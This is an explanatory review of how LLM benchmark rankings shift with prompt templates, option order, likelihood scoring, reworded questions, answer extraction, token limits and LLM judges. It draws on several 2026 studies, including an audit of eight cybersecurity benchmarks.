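Gemma4-31b won 16 configurations, with a median lead of 181.5 questions, and qwen3-14b won eight, with a median lead of 98.5. The other two winners won one configuration each, by one question and by three, so their order under likelihood scoring is close to random. Mixtral-8x7b's win is still surprising, since it ranks eleventh on the reference leaderboard. It won because its score fell less than the others', by about two points from the reference, while llama3.3-70b's fell by about 22 and gemma4-31b dropped to ninth and tenth place.

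The number of possible winners also depends on the mix of questions. TruthfulQA doesn't come with four options per question, so Parupudi's program built them by putting the correct answer first and adding three wrong ones. The reference configuration keeps that order, so A is correct on all 679 of these questions. The model llama3.2-3b scored 19 points higher with the correct answer first than with it last, but ten of the 12 models did worse with it first. Without TruthfulQA, mixtral-8x7b loses its first place, leaving three possible winners.

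Changing the option labels from letters to digits switched the winner from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b. Shuffling the options into six different orders never changed the winner with either type of label.

### Which questions separate neighbouring models

Parupudi next compared each model with the one directly below it on the reference leaderboard, which gives 11 pairs. A question is stable for a pair if neither model's mark on it changes anywhere in the grid, and changeable otherwise. In the invented grid, questions 1 and 4 are stable, and both models get the same mark on each. Model X's one-question lead under K1 comes from question 2, so changeable questions account for 100% of the gap.

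Of the 11 real pairs, one (qwen3-14b and qwen3-32b) was tied under the reference configuration. In the other ten, changeable questions accounted for 95.7% of the score gap on average. On the stable questions, the two models had identical marks in five pairs, differed on a single question in four, and had differences that cancelled out in two. Parupudi concludes that the order of neighbouring models depends on questions that at least one of them answers inconsistently.

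The 95.7% figure is much less surprising given how many questions were changeable. The pairs had between 72 and 336 stable questions out of 3,679, and across the ten pairs with a gap, an average of 95.8% of all questions were changeable. If each gap had been spread evenly over the whole benchmark, changeable questions would have accounted for almost exactly the share that Parupudi reports.

The average also gives every pair the same weight. Gemma4-12b led qwen3-14b by three questions, one of them stable, and that pair alone accounts for most of the shortfall from 100%. Adding up the gaps across all pairs before taking the share gives 99.7%, compared with about 96% if the gaps were spread evenly across questions. The gaps therefore fall on changeable questions more than chance would predict, but this is partly due to how stable questions are defined. Two models can differ on a stable question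 only if one is right under all 26 configurations and the other is wrong under all 26, and a model that leans towards one option position will seldom be wrong under every order.

A tie on the stable questions is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. Llama3.2-3b outscored mixtral-8x7b under none of the 26 configurations and trailed it by about 300 questions under the reference configuration. Yet the two tied on the stable questions, and Parupudi classes their order as "manufactured" along with the other nine. Counting how often a pair changes places seems more useful. Qwen3-4b outscored qwen3-32b under only one configuration, while qwen3-14b outscored gemma4-12b, which ranks just above it, under 21 configurations. On average, a configuration reversed about 29% of the leaderboard's 66 pairs.

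Parupudi argues that difficulty alone doesn't make a question changeable, because a question that a model always gets wrong counts as stable. Questions that separate strong models from weak ones also tended to be more changeable, with a correlation of 0.28. Some of this correlation would arise in any test, because a question that every model always answers correctly is stable and doesn't separate models. Among the 100 questions that separated models best, the mark changed for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for the full set. Shortened benchmarks, which save computing time, often keep these questions. When Parupudi cut the benchmark to 100 questions chosen this way, the number of possible winners rose to 5.7 on average, but it was already 5.1 with 100 random questions.

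### The two configurations without visible options

The lowest score any model got came from likelihood scoring. Gemma4-31b's 31% very probably did too, since the model got at least 41% with digit labels and the original order. Parupudi acknowledges that someone who considers likelihood scoring wrong for chat models would drop both configurations.

A more specific reason to treat them separately is that moving from the reference to a likelihood configuration changes two things. The harness stops reading text the model writes, and the prompt stops listing the options. Biderman and colleagues' ARC figures showed how much the missing options can matter, and that a weaker model can do better without them. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found the same divide between stronger and weaker models among 15 base models. Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with lettered options and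 69.0% under cloze, which leaves the options out of the prompt. Cloze scoring can't properly handle an option like "none of the above", and it showed smaller differences between strong models. The eight weakest models did better under cloze, so Gu and colleagues recommend running both layouts and keeping the better score.

The effect also varies by benchmark. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Removing the options from the prompt lowered average accuracy from 63.6% to 40.1% on MMLU, but raised it from 34.4% to 70.8% on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a text. Parupudi's scores combine both kinds of question, so a model can lose marks on one benchmark and gain them on another in the same run. Both losses and gains make a question count as changeable.

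*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 models by turning each answer option into a full statement and checking whether the model gave the true one the highest probability. Accuracy on this test rose only slowly with model size, while accuracy on written answers rose steeply. When the models were shown the options before their likelihoods were compared, accuracy again rose steeply with size. The effect of Parupudi's third axis may therefore come more from hiding the options than from reading probabilities. The grid has no configuration that lists the options and then compares their likelihoods, which would help separate the two causes. Alzahrani and colleagues tested such a method, which they call hybrid scoring, and recommend it as a compromise because it reduced the models' preference for particular letters.

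Models also differ in how much they lose. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that scores from written answers and from likelihoods differ by 56 points for a Qwen model, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap came from a template that didn't match the position where the harness read the probabilities. Mixtral-8x7b's small loss in Parupudi's grid fits this pattern and suggests that ranking at the top by likelihood depends at least as much on handling the format as on knowledge.

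### The 24 configurations that remain

Without the two likelihood configurations, only gemma4-31b (16 times) and qwen3-14b (eight times) come first. The range of scores is smaller but still wide. In one shuffle of the digit template, llama3.3-70b came second to qwen3-14b with 52.5%, so gemma4-31b scored at most 52.5% there, compared with 88.6% at its best.

This result has a different weakness. The letter and digit templates begin alike but end differently, and only the letter template tells the model to reply with the label "only". A model that starts with an explanation may use up its eight tokens before it reaches the answer, and the harness then marks it wrong. The winning scores are highest in the one template of the four that contains that instruction. Unreadable replies would produce this pattern, but so would real difficulty in matching an answer to its digit. Hua and colleagues found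 that much of the sensitivity to templates disappeared when replies were marked more leniently.

The rule for extracting letter answers may add errors. It converts the reply to capitals first, so it can mistake the word "a" for answer A. The digit rule can't make this mistake, so a wordy model could get some marks by luck with letters that it wouldn't get with digits.

Parupudi's published records include the number of unreadable replies for each question, and the preprint leaves separating them from wrong answers to future work. Until someone does that, the switch from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b shows only which model does better when software reads a digit from the first eight tokens of a reply, not that qwen3-14b knows more of the answers when the options have numbers. The token limit also rules out any reasoning before the answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

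## The same questions in other words

The wording of a benchmark question can also vary without changing the correct answer, just as the template, option order and scoring method can. For *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) built a program called BenchDrift that rewrites benchmark problems and counts how often a model's mark changes. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU and MATH-Hard (harder problems that take several steps).

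### How BenchDrift rewrites a problem

BenchDrift uses three language models besides the model under test. A generator (Mistral-Large) rewrites the problem, and a validator (gpt-oss-120b) discards any version whose answer may have changed. The model under test then answers the original and every remaining version. A judge (Llama-3.3-70B) marks the answers and treats "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer.

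Some of the 32 transformations change only the style, for example by making the request more polite. Others rename things, add a persona such as a chef or a detective, or reorganize the problem as a program or a chain of questions. Software first scans each problem for numbers, names and other features, because some transformations only work on problems that contain them. The validator decides whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer. "Half an hour" can replace "30 minutes", but "72 hours" can't replace "8 days". On average, about 20 versions of each problem remained, with a range from 3 to 92. The tested models reasoned step by step at temperature zero and answered each version once.

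One GSM8K problem has four books on a shelf. The first is 31 mm thick, the second 50 mm, the third 5 mm less than the second, and the fourth twice as thick as the first. Together they are 188 mm thick. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 188 from the original wording. It also got 188 when BenchDrift moved the books to an artist's studio, made the wording more polite, or replaced "second book" with "next book". When BenchDrift turned the problem into a series of smaller questions, Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information.

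That reply may have been right. Thakur and colleagues print this version with a gap in the middle. In the part they print, the question is how much thinner the third book is than the second, which the original stated as a fact. Unless the missing part gives the measurements, the problem can't be solved, and the validator should have rejected it. This transformation, called interrogative expansion, turned a larger share of correct answers into wrong ones than any other.

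### Best-case and worst-case accuracy

Best-case accuracy counts the problems a model solves in at least one wording, including the original, and worst-case accuracy counts those it solves in every wording. They correspond to Parupudi's optimistic and robust accuracy.

On GSM8K, Phi-4 solved 467 of 500 problems (93.4%) in their original wording. It failed at least one rewording of 276 of those, so it solved only 191 problems in every wording, a worst-case score of 38.2%. It also solved 29 of the 33 problems it had originally missed when they were worded differently, which raises its score to 99.2% if a correct answer to any wording counts.

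The worst-case score counts a problem as wrong if the model failed any wording of it, and the best-case score counts it as right if the model solved any wording. No single rewritten version of GSM8K produced either score. The gap between them is the share of problems that the model solved in some wordings and failed in others. It was 61 points for Phi-4 on GSM8K and averaged 74.7 points over all 24 pairs of model and benchmark.

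| GSM8K | Worst case (%) | Original wording (%) | Best case (%) | Correct answers lost in some rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0 | 94.8 | 99.0 | 60 |
| Phi-4 | 38.2 | 93.4 | 99.2 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8 | 82.6 | 97.4 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 48.4 | 91.2 | 94 |

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on the wording, because strong models lose many more problems than they gain. Across the 24 pairs, losses minus gains correlated at 0.98 with accuracy on the original wording. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, because a model at 95% can gain at most five points but lose up to 95. The stronger models in the table lost a smaller share of the answers they originally had right.

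### How far many small risks add up

Many small chances of failure together lower worst-case accuracy, just as they lower robust accuracy. If a model had an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 rewordings of a problem, its average accuracy would be 95%, but it would solve only about 36% of problems (0.95²⁰) in all 20 wordings. This calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Thakur and colleagues. The result is close to Phi-4's worst case, but that doesn't show that the number of rewordings alone explains the low figure.

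Independence is unrealistic, though. A model that solves a problem easily will tend to solve all of its versions, and one that barely solved the original may fail several. If every failure in the example fell on the same 5% of problems, the model would solve every version of the other 95%, and its average score would be the same.

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) measured this clustering. They gave nine models 50 mathematical theorems, each restated in six or seven ways on average, and asked whether each statement was true. They then shuffled each model's marks across the statements, which keeps its accuracy the same but breaks the link between versions of one theorem. On average, the share of theorems a model judged correctly in every version was about nine percentage points higher in the real data than in the shuffled data. The difference was statistically significant for six of the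 eight models they tested this way.

The failure rates in Thakur and colleagues' experiment were also much higher than 5%. The mildest transformation, adding whitespace, made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, and interrogative expansion made 48.9% wrong. If twenty rewordings each caused failures independently at the mildest rate, 8% of correct answers would stay correct under all of them. The eight models kept about 23%, so their failures must have clustered on the same questions too. Their worst-case scores are low mainly because individual rewordings often caused failures, and using many rewordings lowered the scores further.

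It is unclear how many rewordings the figures are based on, because Thakur and colleagues give an average of 20.2 per problem when they describe the setup but about 13 when they analyse how many an evaluator needs. In that analysis, 30% of the problems whose mark could change did so with one rewording, 74% with five and 93% with ten. Worst-case scores from five rewordings and from twenty are therefore not comparable.

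### Whether the rewordings ask the same thing

Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other combinations of generator, validator and judge to see how much their results depended on these helper models. The order of the tested models by fragility hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.98, but the models lost fewer problems. On average, they lost 45.9% of all problems with the original helpers and 34.0% to 36.2% with the others. Changing the generator alone changed the average loss by only 1.7 points, while changing the validator and judge together changed it by 9.7.

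The largest shift, 11.9 points, is well outside the margins of error for individual models, which are at most 4.4 points either way, though Thakur and colleagues describe it as within them. The choice of validator and judge accounts for about a fifth of the measured losses.

Nobody compared the validator's or the judge's decisions with a person's. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge this and call it the most important open question about their exact numbers. A judge that was more lenient with one wording than another could distort the balance of gains and losses. Replacing one language model with another can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

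Thomas and Thomas checked 15 of their own machine-written restatements that reworded logical connectives and found that seven were wrong. The generator had written "if and only if" for theorems that hold in only one direction, so a model that answered "false" was correct. They could find these errors automatically by looking for restatements that at least six of the nine models got wrong after getting the original right. A similar rule flagged four of 129 groups in MathCheck, a published benchmark of reworded mathematics problems. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to last among four models.

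This complicates another of Thakur and colleagues' findings. The models largely agreed on which transformations hurt performance most, with an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper attributes the fragility to the rewordings rather than to the models. But faulty rewordings would produce the same agreement. BenchDrift's transformations include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", so a lenient validator could easily accept versions that no longer have the same answer.

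### How an average stays put while answers change

In Hua and colleagues' template test, average scores stayed steady while individual verdicts changed, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with reworded questions. The study tested 13 models on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of mathematics problems), SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, using free-form answers. On MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 79.2% on the original wording, and 79.2% again when Faghih and colleagues took the majority verdict over all wordings of each problem. Yet the two verdicts differed on 9.7% of the problems, so about 5% must have gone from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. For most models and benchmarks, average accuracy over all wordings stayed within about five points of the original score, and the largest change was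 7.3 points.

Some of the reported instability doesn't affect correctness. On the two factual benchmarks, an answer can be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". Qwen3-1.7B's answers got more than one of these labels on 47% of SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy on that benchmark is about 1%, so most of the changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

Faghih and colleagues filtered their rewordings more strictly than BenchDrift does. A language model had to approve each one, and a second program had to confirm that the rewording and the original implied each other. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 92.4% of pairs for GSM8K and 98.0% for TruthfulQA. The remaining disagreement on GSM8K could still matter, because average accuracy there fell by three to six points in strong and weak models alike, roughly what would happen if the other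 7.6% of rewordings were faulty.

Results from a stricter filter, which also required GPT-5's approval, support this suspicion for the stronger models. With that filter, GPT-4.1's majority verdict differed from the original on 2.0% of GSM8K problems, down from 3.1%. For LLaMA-3 8B the share fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%, so most of that model's instability is probably real.

Average accuracy can't have been this steady in Thakur and colleagues' experiment. They don't report an average over rewordings, but rewriting problems in program form turned 41.2% of correct answers wrong and only 21.6% of wrong answers right. Their models averaged 59% on the original wordings, so these changes would lower accuracy to roughly 44%. BenchDrift's rewordings are often more drastic than Faghih and colleagues' paraphrases, and its looser checks may also let more faulty rewordings through.

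Even on GSM8K's original wording, Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% in Thakur and colleagues' test and 93.2% in Faghih and colleagues' test, a gap far too large to come from the tests' different samples of problems. A token limit that cut off long reasoning could explain the gap, though neither paper confirms this. If so, some of the changes that BenchDrift attributes to wording in this model could depend on whether its reasoning fitted within the limit.

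### Typos, padding and commercial models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test suite from Meta, covers a wider range of changes in four groups: word-level damage (typos, deleted small words, stray spaces, split or merged words), padding (five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt), added text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. Each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. The table shows how far average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell under the most damaging change in each group.

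| Drop (points) | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions lowered scores by about one point or less for every model except GPT-5. This agrees better with Faghih and colleagues' averages than with BenchDrift's high failure rates. Three human annotators also rated the paraphrases, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrase might also make a question easier by standardizing its language.

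Romanou and colleagues claim that frontier models are about as sensitive as smaller open ones. The word-level results support this, but the padding results don't, because with padding both commercial models lost less than two points while the open models lost at least five. GPT-5 also may not represent the frontier well here, since with minimal reasoning it scored 74.0% on the unchanged questions, below Qwen3-32B's 81.5%. It lost 3.7 points when the only change was extra spaces around punctuation, while no other model lost more than 1.1. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so part of GPT-5's drop could be variation between runs.

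They also estimate how much of the variation in a model's marks comes from the changes to the prompt:

total variance = variance between questions' average marks + average variance within questions

The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. For example, if a model always gets one question right and gets another right in half of its versions, the variance between questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125, so the brittleness score is two thirds. The score was around one half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones. Because it is a share of the total variance, it doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that got every question right in 90% of its versions would have a brittleness score of 100%, because its accuracy wouldn't vary between questions.

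A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though many of the shifts were small. When the prompt had no solved examples, the correlation between the old and new rankings averaged between 0.80 and 0.91 for most changes. For comparison, swapping two separate pairs of neighbouring models would give a correlation of 0.89.

The same edit can be harmless in one task and severely lower scores in another. On HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions, readers would still understand a prompt with split words, but models copied the splits into their code, where a broken variable name stops the program from running. Under word-level changes, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%.

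### Which figure suits which use

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *State of What Art?* that different users of a benchmark need different measures of performance across several wordings. Average accuracy suits comparing models for general use, because it estimates how well a model does when nobody knows in advance how people will phrase their questions.

Worst-case accuracy is more useful when a single failure has serious consequences and many people will ask the same thing in their own words. Measuring it requires a fixed list of rewordings that people have checked, because a single faulty one makes a problem count as failed. It greatly underestimates how likely someone who asks a question once is to get a correct answer.

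To compare how consistent models are, Thomas and Thomas use only the 43 theorems that all nine of their models answer correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 failed at least one restatement for 2 of these theorems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 18. Most of Haiku's failures recurred when Thomas and Thomas sampled each answer eight times. The share of theorems with at least one failure still rises with the number of restatements. Faghih and colleagues also report a measure that does not depend on that number, the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get different marks. If a model answers a question correctly in a share p of its wordings, this probability is 2p(1 − p), or 18% when p is 0.9.

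Best-case accuracy has the narrowest use. Faghih and colleagues treat it as a sign of knowledge that a model has but doesn't always retrieve. This is reasonable when the model has to write a name or number that it is unlikely to guess. But on a benchmark with four options per question, a program that guessed at random on each of 20 rewordings would be right at least once on 99.7% of questions. The best-case MMLU scores in Thakur and colleagues' experiment were all lower, between 89.6% and 97.0%.

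## Answer extraction and token limits in eight cybersecurity benchmarks

A score can collapse, even when the questions and their wording stay the same, if the server cuts the model off before it answers or the harness fails to find the answer in the reply. Berriche and colleagues looked for such faults in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, which contain 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They tested ten models: two commercial models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6), four general-purpose open models (Gemma-4, Qwen3.6, Llama-3.3 and GPT-OSS), and four open models specialized in cybersecurity (Primus-Nemotron, Primus-Merged, Foundation-Sec and RedSage-Qwen3).

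Berriche and colleagues checked each of the eight benchmarks for 15 failure modes and found 34 cases out of a possible 120, with at least two in every benchmark. Some faults are in the questions. One answer key gives the length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes instead of 52. Most of the other faults arise when software runs the model or marks its replies.

Missing documentation makes such faults more likely. The documentation and the released code agreed on only 28 of 72 settings, nine for each of the eight benchmarks. No benchmark's documentation listed its stop sequences, and SecBench was released with questions but no prompt or extractor. Berriche and colleagues had to fill these gaps, so some of the "original" scores in their audit are partly reconstructions.

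### Marking stored answers again or collecting new ones

The audit measures most faults with one of two comparisons. *Re-scoring* applies a different marking rule to stored outputs, while *re-generation* runs the model again after changing the prompt, the token limit or another setting that affects the output. New outputs also differ by chance, and Berriche and colleagues did not estimate by how much. This chance variation could account for much of a two-point change in score, though it hardly matters for an 80-point one.

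The prompt for CyberMetric, a 500-question test, specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 questions. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%. Those outputs contained no answers to mark again, so the audit compares Foundation-Sec with the median of the unaffected models, 91.9%, and reports a gap of 90.9 points. This gap includes any real difference in ability between the models. Foundation-Sec scored 85.2% after Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder and standardized the other settings, so the fault probably lowered its score by about 84 points.

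### Output that ended before the answer

RedSage-Bench has 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its released configuration uses a line break as a stop sequence, which works for a model that replies with a single letter. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and the server stopped generating each time its reasoning reached a line break. The harness received empty replies, and the model scored 0.0%. After the problem was fixed, it scored 85.9% overall and between 81.4% and 90.1% on each of the five tasks.

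In the same repair, Berriche and colleagues changed the stop sequence, raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048, and removed the reasoning before looking for the answer. They attribute the 85.9 points to the stop sequence, but they measured its effect together with that of the higher token limit. A hundred tokens would often be too few for both the reasoning and the answer, so removing the line break alone might have recovered much less.

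The paper that introduced the benchmark, *RedSage* (2026), tested Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off. This may be why nobody noticed the problem.

SecEval has 2,189 questions and was run with a limit of five tokens per reply. GPT-5.4 ran through Microsoft's Azure service, which requires a limit of at least 16, so the server rejected every request. The evaluation program saved the error messages as if they were replies and searched them for letters from A to D. The letters it found matched the answer key on six or seven questions, for a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

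GPT-OSS probably had trouble with the same five-token limit, but for a different reason. It reasons before answering, and five tokens leave no room for that. It scored 0.4% on SecEval with the original settings and 72.6% with the standardized ones, though the audit doesn't list this as a token-limit failure.

Scores this close to zero are easy to question because random guessing does better on most multiple-choice tests. But if a token limit cut off only one reply in ten, the lower score would still be believable, and an evaluator would have to look at the outputs to find the problem.

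### Finding the answer in the reply

The code for RedSage-Bench computes three scores from the same outputs and doesn't specify which is official. Exact match requires the whole reply to equal the correct answer. Prefix match only requires the reply to begin with the correct answer, and the third method searches the reply for an answer pattern.

| RedSage-Bench score (%) | Exact match | Prefix match | Pattern search |
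|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25.5 |

Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then continued in prose, which counts as wrong under exact match. Even RedSage-Qwen3, from the same team as the benchmark, scored only 10.8% under exact match.

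The median difference between exact and prefix match was 1.3 points, but the difference was between 24.5 and 79.7 points for four of the ten models and 1.8 points or less for the other six. When the third rule, the pattern search, is included, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores is about 13 points, partly because GPT-OSS gained 25 points from the search. Its score of 25.5% is about what guessing would get with four options, so the search may have been picking up stray letters.

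Extractors also differ in which part of a reply they search. In one CTI-Bench task, the model is instructed to rate the severity of a software vulnerability with a standard code on the last line of its reply, but the released extractor takes the last code anywhere in the reply. AthenaBench's extractor for a similar task reads only the final line. Berriche and colleagues applied both extractors to the same CTI-Bench outputs. The results differed for 30.4% of the replies in which at least one extractor found a code, and for 96.5% of such replies from Primus-Merged. In one 32-line reply, Primus-Merged gave the correct code and then wrote about something else.

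Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, found the same kind of problem in benchmarks for models that can read images. One of them, MMAD, tests whether a model can spot defects in industrial parts. Of its 13 evaluation scripts, eleven take the last option letter in a reply as the answer and two take the first. A reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, repeated the options while it reasoned, and the same outputs scored 78.4% by the last letter and 68.9% by the first. On ScienceQA, the extractor accepted "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms raised Llama-3.2-11B's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

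### What to do with unreadable answers

Another CTI-Bench task describes a known software flaw and asks for its category in a public catalogue of weaknesses. Most of Gemma-4's replies were unusable, and some consisted of one number repeated over and over. The extractor found a category in only two of 1,000 replies, and both were correct. If c is the number of correct answers, v the number of readable ones and n the number of questions, the two possible scores are

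c/v = 2/2 = 100% and c/n = 2/1,000 = 0.2%

The released program drops unreadable replies and divides the number of correct answers by the number of readable replies. A model with few readable replies can therefore get a high score from very few correct answers. Primus-Nemotron scored 100% on one task in the SECURE benchmark this way, although it had answered only 9.4% of the questions correctly.

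Counting every question prevents this and stops a model from gaining by answering only when it is sure. But 0.2% is also a poor estimate of Gemma-4's ability, because the model scored 70.9% on the same task with the standardized settings. No extractor could have found hundreds of correct categories in outputs like the repeated number, so nearly all the improvement must come from the new outputs.

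On five tasks from SECURE and CTI-Bench, counting unreadable replies in the denominator instead of excluding them changed the score by more than five points for 19 of the 50 model-task pairs. None of the 19 involved the two commercial models. The effect was larger on AthenaBench's severity task, where counting unreadable replies lowered scores by a median of 55.9 points and a maximum of 85.4.

Part of that drop comes from the penalty that Berriche and colleagues chose. AthenaBench averages the errors in the severity rating and converts the average into a score:

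score = 100 × max(0, 1 − average error / 7.7)

Each unreadable reply received the largest possible error, 10. Suppose half of a model's replies are unreadable and the rest have an average error of 1. The readable half alone would score 87%. Scoring the unreadable half as zero would lower the total to 43.5%. Giving each unreadable reply an error of 10 instead would raise the average error to 5.5 and lower the total to 28.6%.

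Some scoring programs assign an answer when the model's reply doesn't clearly give one. MMAD's official scorer picks the option whose text most resembles the reply, even if the resemblance is slight. When a model was asked whether a part was defective and replied "The object is a nail", the scorer chose "Yes" and marked it correct. Hasan and Lwowski compared this rule with one that marks unreadable replies wrong. Under the official rule, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% instead of 44.4%, and Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% instead of 52.2%. Three other models always answered with an option letter, and their scores didn't change.

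Without seeing the answer key, people then read 110 of the replies that the answer-extraction code could not parse. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but MMAD's rule had marked 72% correct. Marking them all wrong was also inaccurate, because 17% gave the correct answer in words.

### Two reasoning models under likelihood scoring

RedSage-Bench can also use likelihood scoring, which does not need a readable reply. Switching to it from the pattern search raised Gemma-4's score from 45.7% to 86.6% and lowered Qwen3.6's from 85.9% to 59.2%. The 85.9% comes from the repaired run, so the stop sequence can't explain Qwen3.6's drop.

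With the standardized settings, in which both models write their answers, Gemma-4 averaged 86.9% across the five tasks and Qwen3.6 averaged 87.3%. Likelihood scoring therefore gave a reasonable estimate for Gemma-4 but a very low one for Qwen3.6, probably because it compares the letters before Qwen3.6 can reason. GPT-OSS scored 26.7% under likelihood scoring and about 85% with the standardized settings, which fits this explanation.

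The median difference between the two methods was 2.8 points for the eight open models. Berriche and colleagues couldn't include the commercial models because the services that run them did not provide the necessary probabilities. On MMLU-CS, the 100 security questions from MMLU, none of the eight models did worse under likelihood scoring, and Qwen3.6 did 23 points better. The direction of the effect can therefore change with the benchmark, even for the same model.

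### How typical the largest effects are

The headline figures in the audit come from the worst-affected models.

| Change | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) | Models in the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or prefix match, RedSage-Bench | 79.7 | 1.3 | all 10 |
| Likelihood or generative scoring, RedSage-Bench | 40.9 | 2.8 | 8 open models |
| Greedy decoding or sampling, CyberMetric | 40.0 | 1.9 | all 10 |
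| No examples, examples or step-by-step prompt, AthenaBench | 40 | 7 | all 10 |
| Dropping or penalizing unreadable replies, AthenaBench | 85.4 | 55.9 | 9 affected |
| Placeholder in the prompt, CyberMetric | 90.9 | 81.3 | 4 affected |

The 1.9-point median for decoding is calculated from the audit's scores for each model. The stop sequence and the token limit have no median because the audit attributes each failure to a single model.

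The medians over affected models are not comparable with the other medians. Six models had no trouble with CyberMetric's placeholder, so its median effect over all ten would be close to zero. In the audit, a setting usually makes little difference to most models but greatly lowers the scores of a few. For example, switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised Primus-Merged's CyberMetric score from 17.2% to 57.2%, because under greedy decoding the model often continued the instructions instead of answering. Primus-Nemotron gained 11.4 points, and the other eight models moved by three points or less.

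### Rankings under common settings

Berriche and colleagues then ran all the benchmarks through one harness. It uses greedy decoding, each model's own chat format, no stop sequences and a token limit suited to the task. Every question counts in the total, and GPT-5.4 extracts and marks the answers.

Between the original and standardized rankings, every one of the ten models except GPT-5.4 moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Of the 80 pairs of model and benchmark, 35 showed a move that large. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on every benchmark. The rank correlation between the two rankings was between 0.42 and 0.73 on six benchmarks, 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on MMLU-CS. All four specialized models fell on MMLU-CS. Primus-Nemotron, for example, went from first place with 87% to eighth with 76%.

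The two worst failures did not affect these rank changes. Berriche and colleagues list GPT-5.4 as unchanged in first place on SecEval, so its original rank must come from its repaired score of 81.4%. Its unrepaired score of 0.3% would have put it last, and it would then have risen nine places. The original ranking on RedSage-Bench also uses Qwen3.6's repaired score.

Berriche and colleagues resampled the questions 5,000 times to check whether the choice of questions could explain the moves. Each of the 35 large moves kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. The check understates the uncertainty because they resampled only the standardized results and treated the original ranking as exact. Close scores are still hard to separate. On SecBench, for example, the margins of error overlap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (89.7%), Qwen3.6 (89.1%) and GPT-5.4 (87.7%).

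Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in rankings when they varied only how they treated unreadable replies. The larger shifts in the cybersecurity audit came from changing many settings together, including some that had stopped models from answering at all.

The standardized ranking also reflects more than the correction of faults in the original runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.0% to 71.8% on SecEval and from second place to seventh. In its original run, it gave a single letter on 10.8% of the questions with several correct answers, which the audit attributes to conflicting instructions. That fault would have lowered the original score, so repairing it can't explain the fall. Berriche and colleagues present their harness as a diagnostic tool and don't claim that it is correct for every use.

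### Relying on an LLM judge

GPT-5.4 is both the judge and one of the ten models, so it might favour its own answers. To check, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the stored outputs of the other nine models again on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4's score was only 0.22 points higher when it judged itself than when Claude judged it.

People also checked the judge's verdicts, which were right on all 80 replies in a random sample. They were right on 113 of 120 difficult replies, in which the judge had found no answer or had disagreed with a simple pattern-matching program. The seven mistakes included both undeserved credit and missed answers. The judge and the program disagreed on about 12% of the multiple-choice replies.

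The judge has the answer key while it extracts the answer, which could make it more likely to find the correct answer in an ambiguous reply. Its instructions tell it not to infer or improve an answer, and in one case it gave no credit for a Llama-3.3 reply that included the right category early on but then contradicted it and gave no final answer. Hiding the key during extraction, as Hasan and Lwowski did, would remove this risk.

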